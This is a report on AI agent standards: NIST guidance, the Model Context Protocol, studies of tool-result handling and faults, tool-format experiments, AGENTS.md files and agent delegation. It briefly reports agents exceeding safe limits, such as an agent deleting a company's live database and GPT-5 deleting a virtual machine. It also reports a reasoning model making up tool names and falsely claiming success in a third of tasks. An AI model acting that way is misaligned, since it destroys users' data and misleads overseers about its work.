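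None of these documents is a technical specification that a tester could check a product against, and all of them are voluntary. The incident practices are also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may apply to companies that deploy them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves companies harmed by agents exposed. Parnes works for a security vendor, but the practices' intended audience supports the complaint. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's general guide to security incidents and to write guidance on autonomous agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft asked for new definitions because the existing ones don't fit an agent that does harm using access it is allowed to have.

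Voluntary guidance can become hard to refuse. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to ask for them. Pillsbury predicts something similar for procurement and financial supervision, based on the influence of NIST's earlier frameworks. If they are right, companies have another reason to want a common specification. After an accident, a company that followed one could point to a published standard, while a company with its own controls would have to justify its whole design to a judge, even if its controls were just as good.

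### The case against standardising now

Companies are still learning how to control agents, and a standard could commit them to a poor method. TechNet, a US trade association for technology companies, gave NIST this warning about rigid or premature mandates, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For example, if a 2026 standard required a manager to approve every refund above £50, and shops later found that holding refunds for a day caught more mistakes, they would still have to keep the approvals to conform.

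TechNet wants standards to specify outcomes, as it says aviation regulators did, and leave the method open. A standard could require that no unauthorised payment leaves the account and let each company choose between approvals, delays or a new method. This works where a tester can measure the outcome. There is no agreed way yet to measure whether an agent generally pays the right people, and Wallsten and Oh Lam report that filers asked for benchmarks and reliability tests for agents, among other things. Until those exist, standards for outcomes that are harder to measure will have to specify methods or remain vague.

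Version numbers are another remedy. Microsoft's example policy file is marked as following version 0.3.1-beta of the specification, so a later version can change the design without confusing older software. But a supplier and a customer must then support the same version, and old versions with known faults can stay in use for years. A small common core needs to change less often. Microsoft's specification fixes when checks happen and which decisions they can return, and leaves the rules themselves to existing policy languages. Two companies can therefore use the same format with completely different rules about what an agent may do.

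Large suppliers may also steer a standard towards what they already sell. Wallsten and Oh Lam think this is difficult for now, because the filers work on many different parts of agent systems and no part is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the result. They worry more that NIST will pick one firm's design. Several firms are offering their own approach to agent identity, and if NIST picks one, every competitor has to build to it. Small developers have the most to lose because compliance costs them more relative to their size, though only one filer, the App Association, raised this directly. Open licences help a little. Microsoft lets anyone copy and modify its code, but a small firm that does so still has to follow whatever version its customers use.

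Rival standards could recreate the fragmentation they are meant to end. Microsoft, Cao and colleagues, and Kumar and Jha all criticize incompatible approaches, and each adds a new one. In the review example, if customers split between four certificates and every supplier needs all of them, 20 assessments become 80 and the total rises from 12,400 hours to 19,600. That is still less than half of the 40,000 hours for separate reviews, so a few competing standards would reduce the saving but not eliminate it. Formats for different layers need not compete. For example, Cao and colleagues use the Model Context Protocol to connect agents to tools, and their own format to define which tools an agent may use.

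The most common request in the NIST filings was to add agent-specific requirements to existing frameworks rather than create a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft both took this position. This would spare companies a second set of audits, though it also suits large firms that have already paid to comply with the existing frameworks.

The right controls also depend on what an agent does. A £50 refund limit may suit a shop that sells kettles, but it would force a travel agency to send nearly every refund to a manager. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, has called for governance that varies with risk and context, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. One option is to write sector profiles, which adapt a general standard to particular industries. The general standard might require a spending limit that the model can't override,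 and the profile for retailers might include a method for setting it. NIST invited the finance, health care and education sectors to separate listening sessions, which could provide material for such profiles.

Profiles still leave decisions to each company because two travel agencies may differ as much as a travel agency and a shop. Each decision lengthens the local check. In the review example, if each check grows from ten hours to 38, the 1,000 checks and 20 shared assessments take 40,400 hours in total, slightly more than if every customer had reviewed every supplier separately.

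## How does a shared tool protocol work, and what does it leave undefined?

Without a shared protocol, a developer has to write separate code to connect each agent to each payment system. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the payment company writes one *server*, a program that offers its tools in a common format, and any harness that contains an MCP *client* can use it. The protocol specifies the messages between client and server. It leaves the harness's developer to decide what happens to a message after it arrives, and it can't ensure that the agent chooses the right action.

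### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the refund shop's payment company runs an MCP server. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description and an *input schema*, which defines the fields that a call may contain. The entry for the refund tool might be:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
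  "description": "Refund an order. Amounts are in pounds.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "maximum": 50 },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The harness adds this entry to the text it gives the model. The description helps the model decide when to use the tool, and the schema lets ordinary software reject calls that don't match it. Here the software would reject a refund of £400 but accept one of minus £40, because the schema sets a maximum but no minimum. MCP requires the schema to be valid, but the server's developer has to choose the right limits.

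The list may also depend on the client's credentials. An agent with read-only access might receive `look_up_order` and never learn that `issue_refund` exists.

When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server must check the arguments before it runs the function. It then returns a result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
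  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded £40 on order 48213." }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "order_id": 48213, "refunded": 40 },
  "isError": false
}
```

The `content` field holds text, images, audio or links to files. The optional `structuredContent` field holds data that software can read without interpreting a sentence. The `isError` flag shows whether the tool failed.

The server reports failures to the client in two ways. If the call names a tool that doesn't exist, or the request is malformed, the server returns a *protocol error* with a numeric code. If the tool exists but can't complete the call, perhaps because the payment service is down or the amount is too high, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text. The specification recommends that clients pass these explanations to the model so it can correct the call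 and try again.

When a tool call succeeds, the harness can give the model the sentence, the structured data or both. MCP doesn't specify which, and much of what goes wrong after a valid message depends on that choice.

### The revision of July 2026

MCP's maintainers published a major revision on 28 July 2026. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change is that clients and servers no longer open a session. Previously, they began with a handshake, and the server used a session number to link later requests to that handshake. A company running ten copies of its server had to send each request to the right copy or give all ten a shared store of sessions. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy can answer it.

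A server that has to remember something between calls now returns an explicit identifier. For example, a server might create a shopping basket and return `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in every later call about that basket. The maintainers say this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier, but they give no figures. The model also has to copy the identifier correctly. If a customer has two baskets open and the model writes the wrong basket's identifier, format and permission checks would miss this semantic error.

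The revision also makes it easier for a server to pause a call and request confirmation. The server returns a request for more information, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Earlier versions needed a connection that stayed open throughout. Supabase, a database company, says in the announcement that it can now ask the user to confirm a query that would delete data. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the company's cloud provider had no such step. Confirmation protects data only if a person reads the request, and a developer could program a harness to accept every request automatically.

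Smaller changes include putting the tool's name in the message header, so a company's gateway can block a call without reading the rest of the message. Features that the maintainers plan to remove, including the protocol's own logging, will keep working for at least twelve months, so old and new versions will be in use together. The next revision is in preparation, and Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*, an index of the project's blog, includes a post about a new release manager for that revision.

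### Connecting agents to other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a description of its skills, and another agent can send it a whole task and receive updates and results. An MCP server, by contrast, offers tools, and the agent using them decides how to combine them. The refund agent might use MCP to look up an order, and A2A to ask a courier company's agent to find out whether the parcel was damaged on the way. The courier's agent would choose its own tools, and the shop might see only the answer.

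This makes it easier for the two sides to misunderstand each other, because a task described in ordinary language is less precise than a call with typed fields. For example, one company's agent read the coffee order as 18 bags, while the other's read it as 18 crates.

### Four claims about a message

Developers often say that two systems "work together" when they have shown only that one can read the other's messages. The phrase may cover at least four separate claims. Suppose the shop's order system returns the text "Order 48213: one kettle, £40" and the structured value `refundable: false`, because the customer has already been refunded.

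| Claim | How it could be false in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| The message is valid | The result lacks a field that MCP requires |
| The meaning survives | The framework passes on the text and drops `refundable: false` |
| The receiving program can use it | The value survives inside a longer text, but the shop's code looks for a separate field |
| The action is right | All the information arrives, and the agent pays the refund anyway |

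A failure in one row doesn't always cause a failure in the next. An agent that never receives `refundable: false` might still refuse the refund because it has read the customer's earlier messages. Only the first claim is about the protocol itself, and it is the easiest to test.

### Valid results that change inside the harness

Most developers rely on a framework to unpack MCP results. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) tested whether four Python integrations, from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Microsoft, keep the information that a later program might need. The study ran 18 fixtures, which are prepared tool results with known contents, through each integration three times. It recorded what reached the developer's application code and what the framework prepared for the model. The tests did not run a model, so a model could not have caused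 any of the changes.

The main test used 14 fixtures. Four tested structured values, including empty and missing ones, two tested the error flag, and eight tested content such as text, images, audio and links. Patodiya wrote a requirement for each type, such as that a program must be able to recover the exact value from a separate field. A fixture counted as a divergence if, at the same stage, at least one framework met the requirement and at least one did not. Thirteen of the 14 diverged, and plain text was the only type of result that all four frameworks preserved.

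| Framework | Structured values kept for application code | Structured values kept for the model | Content items kept for the model | Content items kept, if a missing field and an empty one count as the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenAI | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| LangChain | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Microsoft | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

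OpenAI's framework also kept the error flag for application code but left it out of the model's input. The model would then have to tell from the wording of the result that a refund had failed.

Whether a change matters depends on the receiving program. In most of its failures on content items, OpenAI's framework had only added empty optional fields. A program that treats an empty field like a missing one would lose nothing, and by that standard OpenAI's score rises from one to seven. The total stays at 13 divergences because LangChain's and Microsoft's frameworks still fail. The total also depends on which frameworks are compared. Without Google's, the strict count falls to six, because no framework would meet the requirement on the other seven fixtures, leaving nothing to diverge from.

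A receiving program can sometimes recover a lost value by searching the text. Patodiya used 96 observations from six of the fixtures to compare a program that reads only the separate field with one that falls back on data written in the text.

| Outcome | Separate field only | Field, then text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including correctly finding no value | 49 | 74 |
| Required value missing | 45 | 1 |
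| Wrong value | 0 | 5 |
| Value returned where the source had none | 2 | 9 |
| Ambiguous or unreadable | 0 | 7 |

The fallback recovers far more values, but wrong or spurious ones rise from two to 14. A stricter input format can similarly replace rejected calls with wrong ones. A payment program can stop when a value is missing, but it may act on a wrong one. In one fixture, the structured field contained "deny" and the text contained "allow". The fallback program read "allow" with OpenAI's default setting and "deny" with a documented option switched on. LangChain's equivalent option exposed both answers, so the program could at least detect the conflict.

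These figures don't measure how often agents fail in use. Patodiya chose fixtures with the features most likely to cause trouble, so a company whose tools return only plain text might never meet the problem. Patodiya also set the requirements. The tests covered particular versions of four frameworks, with the November 2025 version of MCP, and didn't measure whether any model would have acted differently. An early version of the scoring software missed one of 12 planted faults, and correcting it raised the number of divergences from 11 to 13.

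MCP's maintainers have accepted that the problem is real. According to Patodiya, their August 2026 roadmap states that a server's developer can't know which form of a result a client will show the model. An open proposal, aimed at a revision in December 2026, would replace the current fields with versions of the result for different audiences. The maintainers had not adopted the proposal when the study appeared.

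### What software can learn from a failed call

An agent whose refund request fails could correct the amount, log in again, wait, try another tool or give up. Retrying immediately is sometimes dangerous, because if the refund went through but the reply got lost, a second call could refund the customer twice.

*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examines how far the result of a failed call helps software choose what to do next. Mehan took a stratified random sample of 54 projects from the official MCP registry. Fifteen advertised a server that outsiders could reach, and ten of those responded. Mehan provoked 21 harmless failures: ten calls to tools that didn't exist, seven arguments of the wrong type, three invalid values and one failed authentication. For each, Mehan recorded what software could establish from typed fields such as `isError` and error codes alone,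 and what it could establish if something also interpreted the text.

| What the result establishes | From typed fields | With the text interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs fixing | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

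In three cases the server returned a response that looked like a success, and the failure appeared only in the text. In eight others it returned an error code that meant the request needed to be fixed. The server used the same code for unknown tools and bad arguments, so software couldn't distinguish between them.

These results are less bad for an AI agent than the middle column suggests, because a language model can read the text, which usually named the cause and the faulty item. The typed fields matter more for the ordinary software around the model, such as a harness that automatically retries failed calls or counts errors for a dashboard. That software would have recorded three of the 21 failures as successes.

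The last row is the most worrying for refunds, but this sample tests it poorly. Mehan avoided causing timeouts, overloads or half-finished operations on other people's servers, which are the failures where a retry can do harm. Regardless of the sample, an ordinary failed result in the July 2026 revision has no standard field for the cause, how long to wait before retrying, or whether a retry is safe. The shop can protect itself by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment system refuse to process the same reference twice.

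A standard error code might not help the model much on its own. Mehan showed the failures to two small models, with 3.2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, both with and without a code for the cause. The larger model chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 attempts without the code and 39 with it. The smaller one chose it in six without the code and five with it. Both did much better when the message also stated the right action, but that mainly tests whether a model follows instructions. Models this small are also poor guides to the ones companies deploy, and Mehan calls the study illustrative because no one else classified the failures.

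### Faults in real MCP servers

Two research groups have looked for faults in the wild by reading bug reports on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss problems.

In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) chose the 200 projects with the most fault-related reports from 473 actively maintained server projects. After filtering, two researchers classified 833 discussions of confirmed faults in running servers. Of these, 23 per cent involved faults in declaring tools, running them or returning their results. Another 18 per cent involved data that didn't fit its schema or that later code couldn't handle, and 17 per cent involved errors in stored state or configuration.

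Some of these faults produce no error message. In one note-taking project, a search returned nothing for addresses written with underscores, although matching notes existed. An agent that received this valid but empty reply would have no reason to try again. In the refund shop, a similar fault might lead the agent to tell a customer that her order doesn't exist.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects that use MCP's official Python library. About one in eight (407) concerned MCP, and most of the others concerned ordinary matters such as user interfaces and databases. The paper sorted the MCP faults by the part of the system where a developer would have to fix them.

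| Where the fault lies | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 32% |
| Between the server and the application that hosts the agent | 29% |
| In the server's own set-up | 27% |
| Documentation | 7% |
| General programming | 5% |

Many of these faults are mundane. In 49 cases, the server lacked a software package it needed or had an incompatible version. A message protocol can't prevent this, because the server may fail before it sends a message. Owotogbe and colleagues excluded 489 discussions of build and environment errors, which partly explains why set-up problems feature less in their results.

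Both groups surveyed developers to check their categories. Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 people and received 55 replies. For each of the 27 subcategories of fault, at least a quarter of respondents had encountered an example, and 67 per cent had encountered faults in passing on a tool's result. The abstract gives the average number of subcategories encountered as 20, but the detailed results imply about 12. In the survey by Taraghi and colleagues, problems in handling tool responses were the most common, at 67 per cent. Many developers in both surveys had trouble with tool results, which fits Patodiya's tests of the frameworks.

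Neither study shows how often MCP servers fail, because companies fix many faults privately and nobody counted the successful calls. Owotogbe and colleagues collected their data in September 2025, before the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake. That change should eliminate some of the start-up faults they found, but the new identifiers may cause others.

### What conformance tests can catch

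MCP's official test suite captures the messages a program sends and checks them against the specification. Such tests can detect a reply that omits the number of the request it answers, an error in the wrong format, or structured data that doesn't match the published schema. These faults appear in the bug reports, and fixing one in a shared library can repair every server built on it. The official Ruby library has a 100 per cent pass rate, according to Model Context Protocol's blog.

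A perfect score doesn't cover anything the specification only recommends, such as letting a person refuse a tool call. A harness can therefore conform even if it never asks anyone before deleting a database. Other rules are mandatory but too vague to test fully. Servers must have "proper access controls", but a tester can't decide what is proper without knowing, for example, who should be allowed to issue refunds.

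Message tests also stop before the framework unpacks the result. While developing the scoring software, Patodiya made 36 changes that altered a result's meaning but kept its format valid. A check of the format alone detected none of them because it has no information about what the result should mean.

Developers can cover part of this gap with a test. The shop could feed its harness a fixed result containing `refundable: false`, then check that the value reaches the code that approves payments and that this code blocks the payment. The test needs no language model and takes seconds, so the shop could run it whenever it updates its framework.

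## Do agents complete more tasks when tools and instructions follow a common format?

Agents usually complete more tasks when they have tools that suit the work. It is much less clear whether giving those tools a common format helps further, because few experiments have varied only the format.

A test in the refund shop would give the agent the same refund tool once through MCP and once through the shop's own code, with the same description and limits. Any difference in completed refunds would come from the format. Most researchers have instead compared an agent that has MCP tools with one that has no tools or has to click through a website. Those comparisons mainly measure the value of having a tool. MCP may make it more likely that a shop has one, since connecting it can take only an hour, but these experiments wouldn't measure that benefit.

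### The same information in three formats

Sigdel and Baral came closest to a clean test in their pilot study of software-diagnosis tasks. For each tool, they wrote one master list of fields, types and permitted values, and generated three versions of the tool's description from it. The first was prose and the second was JSON Schema. The third used the same schema and added a structured error message that named the faulty field whenever the model made a malformed call. All three descriptions contained the same information about the tools, so the prose and schema versions differed only in presentation.

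The schema reduced malformed calls but increased semantic errors, and adding the structured error messages changed neither average. The model completed no task in any format, so Sigdel and Baral could not compare the formats on their main measure, task success within three or five steps.

The identical averages suggest that the model didn't use the error messages at all. That is plausible for a model with half a billion parameters, but the result is weak evidence about the models that companies deploy. A stronger model might read that £400 exceeds a maximum of £50 and correct the call at the first attempt.

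Counting semantic errors also involved some judgement. For each task, Sigdel and Baral listed acceptable sequences of tool calls and counted a valid call as an error if it fitted none of them. This could penalise a sensible approach they had not thought of, although that probably happened rarely with a model that never finished a task.

In a second study, *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether a schema helps software recover after a failed call. They ran three simple programs, none containing a language model, on 1,000 simulated tasks in which tools were made to fail. Some tools timed out or changed their format, while others refused the call because of a request limit or missing authorisation.

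A program that used the schema to repair its calls recovered in about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed formats, while the basic program recovered in none. Both still completed 25 per cent of tasks overall, and success on the timeout tasks rose only from 49.9 to 50.2 per cent, so most of the recoveries can't have changed whether a task succeeded. Neither program completed any task with a request limit or an authorisation failure. A schema can help software correct an argument of the wrong type, but it can't supply a missing permission. Unlike the scripted programs, an AI agent might find another way to finish some of these tasks.

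### Tools for questions that don't need them

Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Help or Hurdle?* that MCP tools made models less accurate. They tested six commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, on 25 existing sets of comprehension questions, exam questions and programming problems. The models answered first without tools, and then with 30 suites of MCP tools, such as web search and Wikipedia, which they were told to use.

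Accuracy was on average 9.5 per cent lower in relative terms with the tools, so a score of 80 would drop to about 72. The figure averages declines of 1.4 per cent on comprehension, 10.2 per cent on reasoning and 17 per cent on programming, although the paper's programming scores imply a decline of about 14 per cent. Models differed widely. GPT-4's score on one set of maths questions rose from 0.39 to 0.65, while Qwen-2.5's score on a set of Python problems fell from 0.79 to 0.38.

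Most of these questions already contain the information a model needs to answer them. If a model can solve a programming problem unaided, a web search adds little and may distract it. Song and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it, for example by varying how relevant the search results were.

The comparison may also make the tools look less useful than they are. Models often didn't use the tools when instructed to, so Song and colleagues counted only the runs in which a model called one. If models call tools mainly on harder questions, and the scores without tools cover every question, then the scores with tools come from a harder set of questions.

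The extra text increased the input by between 3.25 and 236.5 times, depending on the model and the type of question. For Claude 4, the comprehension questions took about 40,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) without tools and 9.5 million with them.

Song and colleagues also wrote 160 prompts that do need a tool, such as questions about today's weather. GPT-4 called a suitable tool for 10 per cent of them at first and for 34 per cent after a follow-up message, while Llama-4 did so every time. The study did not measure whether the models answered these prompts correctly, although these are the questions on which tools should help most.

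### Tools for work that needs them

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated software company, where the agents had to manage projects, code, files and messages. Most of the 175 tasks require the agent to find or change something in the company's systems, so it can't complete them from memory.

Each model tried the tasks in three ways: using a text-based web browser, searching for suitable tools among more than 18,000, and using a small set of tools the researchers had picked for each task.

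| Model | Browser | Searches for tools | Hand-picked tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 23% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 27% | 36% |
| o3 | 23% | 37% | 41% |
| Average tasks completed | 29% | 35% | 43% |
| Average cost per task | $4.18 | $2.12 | $1.89 |

On the main score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, hand-picked tools added 13.79 points to the browser's result, and searching for tools added 5.39. The results for searching are the better guide to practice because companies can't hand-pick tools for every request.

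Finding the right tool was only part of the difficulty. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with hand-picked tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these tasks, it found the right tools but did not follow the instructions. When asked to delete every code repository, for example, it made the semantic error of deleting only some.

The same tool format helped little with harder tasks. On Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, the best three models completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a named resource, but only one of seven complex ones, such as repairing a broken application. The models tended to assume the most common cause of a problem and often didn't check whether their repair had worked. In one task, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake and could not undo the deletion.

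The experiment by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues supports the claim that agents work better with direct functions than with a text browser. The researchers credit MCP's standardised access to tools, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of standardisation. They created most of the tools by converting the services' existing programming interfaces to MCP, and they did not test an agent that called those interfaces directly, which might have done just as well.

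In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave tools to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Reviewers judged that 250 of the 361 tasks could be done more efficiently with at least one of the 158 tools. With a limit of 15 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 6.3 per cent of those tasks without the tools and 24.9 per cent with them. It completed about 10 per cent of the other 111 tasks in both cases. This is good evidence that the tools caused the improvement, since a general change in the agent's behaviour would probably have affected both groups of tasks.

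Models that were already good at using the screen gained less. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet's overall success rate rose from 40.1 to 43.3 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL's rose by less than one point, and its average number of steps increased from 31 to 37.

Companies might see smaller gains because some of the tools were derived from the benchmark's tasks. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve those tasks, then turned the working solutions into 72 candidate tools. Reviewers removed tools useful for only one task, but the rest probably still fit these tasks unusually well.

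Giving an agent more tools can also make it perform worse. Gemini normally had only the tools relevant to the application it was using, listed alphabetically, and its success rate was 20.5 per cent. When Jia and colleagues gave it all 158 tools, the rate fell to 15.5 per cent. When they gave it only the relevant tools but in random order, the rate was 22.7 per cent. A gain of one or two points from some other change is therefore hard to interpret, because changing the order alone can move the result by two points.

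### Why tools help in one test and hurt in another

The effect of a tool depends on what the agent would do without it. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, models without tools answered directly, which they already did well. In the other two experiments, agents without tools had to work slowly through web pages or a screen. A refund tool would therefore help an agent that now has to click through the payment company's website, but a search tool would probably not help it explain a returns policy already in its prompt.

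The same difference explains why tools raised costs in one study and halved them in another. Song and colleagues added search results to short questions, which gave the models more to read, while TheMCPCompany replaced whole web pages with short tool results.

The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), published in August, more recently tested agents that can use both a screen and MCP tools. Tools could help with 230 of its 309 tasks, but one model used them in only 17.8 per cent of all tasks and another, a reasoning model, in 10.4 per cent. The reasoning model never used the spreadsheet tools and made up tool names. It also wrongly reported success in 33 per cent of tasks, compared with 21.7 per cent for the other model.

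In the word-processing tasks, the agents used a tool about half the time, and they succeeded far less often when they used one. The paper attributes this partly to the agents using tools on harder tasks and partly to calls with the wrong arguments. In this test, connecting a tool didn't ensure that an agent would use it, or use it well, but the two models tested can't represent everything available in 2026.

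### Better descriptions

A tool with a valid schema can still have a misleading description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 misdescribed what a parameter means and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returns. Suppose the refund tool's description gives amounts in pounds while its code expects pence. To refund a £40 kettle, the agent would send 40 and the customer would get 40p, even though the call matches the schema.

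The most common defect, found in 73 per cent of servers, was a tool name that another tool also used, such as `read_file`. A shared name causes confusion only when an agent has both tools available, so this defect is less serious than its frequency makes it look.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such defects by writing different descriptions for tools that ran identical code and recording which tool GPT-4o mini chose.

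| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the tool is for and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Matches what the code does | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Covers parameters, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Leaves out irrelevant detail | 10.6% | 9.1% |

They then took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72 per cent of the time, against the 20 per cent expected by chance. They did not report how often it chose the same server before the rewrite, which would be a better baseline because the model may already have favoured some of those servers.

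This is useful to a supplier who wants agents to choose its product, but it doesn't show that agents complete more tasks, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure. If all five suppliers rewrote their descriptions, each would still get a fifth of the calls on average. And because the five servers do the same job, choosing one over another may not change the outcome. Better descriptions should matter more when the tools differ, for example when an agent has to choose between refunding an order and cancelling it. The study also used only one small model.

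### Common instruction files

AGENTS.md is an open convention for giving coding agents instructions. A developer puts a file with that name in a project, and the agent reads it before starting work. Over 60,000 public projects had such a file when *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect. The convention mainly standardises the file's name and location, and the contents are ordinary text. Comparing an agent with and without the file therefore tests whether extra instructions help, not whether a common format for them does.

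Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two sets of programming tasks. The first set had 300 tasks from popular projects, and the second had 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added instruction files. An agent completed a task if its code passed all the tests.

Files that the agents generated lowered success by 0.5 per cent on the first set and 2 per cent on the second. Files that developers provided raised it by 2.4 per cent. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised costs by 20 and 23 per cent, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19 per cent.

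The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Many instruction files included an overview of the project, but this didn't help the agents find the code they had to change any sooner.

Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent tried every task three times with no file, three times with the whole file in its prompt, and three times with reference pages it could consult when needed.

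| | No file | Whole file in prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences are small enough to be chance, and the experiment could have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

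Khatri also found that in attempts that narrowly failed, the agents had usually made a mistake in design or logic, such as retrying after a login expired instead of renewing it in advance. No general guide to the project would have covered this. In 36 more runs on two such tasks, the instructions never helped an agent pass a task that it failed without them.

Instructions seem more useful when they contain a fact the agent would otherwise learn slowly. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and took 23 per cent less time. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, so it may not appear in other experiments. It is consistent with a study by Lulla and colleagues (2026), described by Khatri, in which AGENTS.md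 files reduced running time and the amount of text that agents produced.

Passing tests is also only part of what an instruction file is for. A company may want agents to use its own tools or follow its naming rules even if doing so doesn't affect whether the tests pass. The agents' use of uv suggests that a file can influence such choices, but like any instruction in a prompt, it can't enforce them.

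### One agent design on several runtimes

*Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) proposes a common format for defining a whole agent. A developer defines the agent and its workflow once, and adapters let that definition run on different runtimes (the software that executes it), including the popular frameworks LangGraph and AutoGen.

The specification's developers ran the same designs on four runtimes to show that it allows consistent comparisons between them. This could help a company choose a runtime, because a difference in results is more likely to come from the runtime when the design stays the same. The test doesn't show whether the specification makes agents more successful, because that would require comparing each agent with an equivalent one written in the framework's own code.

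A shared design also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on every runtime. Patodiya's tests of MCP frameworks suggest that, even with an identical definition, a refund agent could see `refundable: false` on one runtime and miss it on another. A company that moves an agent to a new runtime still has to test it there.

### The experiments compared

The table separates changes to a format from the addition of tools or information.

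| Intervention | Errors reduced | Errors unchanged or increased | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema instead of prose | Malformed calls and execution errors | Semantic errors rose, and no task succeeded | No figures | Very weak: one tiny model, eight tasks |
| Structured error messages added to a schema | None | Malformed calls and semantic errors | No figures | Very weak: the same pilot |
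| MCP tools for questions that rarely need them | None on average, though GPT-4 improved on some | Wrong answers rose for most models | 3.25 to 236.5 times more input | Moderate: six models, but possibly an uneven comparison |
| MCP tools instead of a browser | Failed office tasks | Failures on complex cloud tasks stayed common | About half as much per task | Moderate for having tools; none for the format |
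| MCP tools added to screen control | Failures on tasks that suit the tools | Failures on most other tasks | Fewer steps for most models | Moderate for having tools; some tools came from the test's own tasks |
| Better tool descriptions | None measured directly, but the model chose the better-described tool more often | Task success not measured | Time to write and update them | Weak for task success: one small model |
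| AGENTS.md files | Possibly wasted test runs in one project | Failed programming tasks | About 20% more in the larger study | Moderate against a large gain in success; a small one remains possible |
| One agent design on several runtimes | Not tested | Not tested | Work to build and maintain adapters | None on whether the format improves success |

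## How can an organisation tell which agent acted and on whose authority?

Suppose a shop's purchasing log contains the entry "Maya, £460, kettles". Maya may have placed the order herself, or an agent may have used her account. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to give the agent its own identity and link each action to the person who permitted it.

*Authentication* means checking who or what is making a request, and *authorisation* means deciding what it may do. *Delegation* passes part of a person's authority to an agent while keeping a record of whose authority it was. A company needs all three, because an agent that can prove its identity may still have no permission to buy anything, or may have permission but be acting for the wrong person.

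### One purchase, step by step

Maya manages stock at the hypothetical refund shop. At 10:00 she signs in to the shop's identity system and allows the stock agent to buy kettles for up to £500 in total until 18:00. She doesn't give the agent her password.

The agent proves its own identity with a private key, a secret that no other program holds. The identity system then sends it a *token*, a signed block of data that other software can check. This one is valid for ten minutes:

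```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "stock-agent-7" },
  "aud": "purchasing-service",
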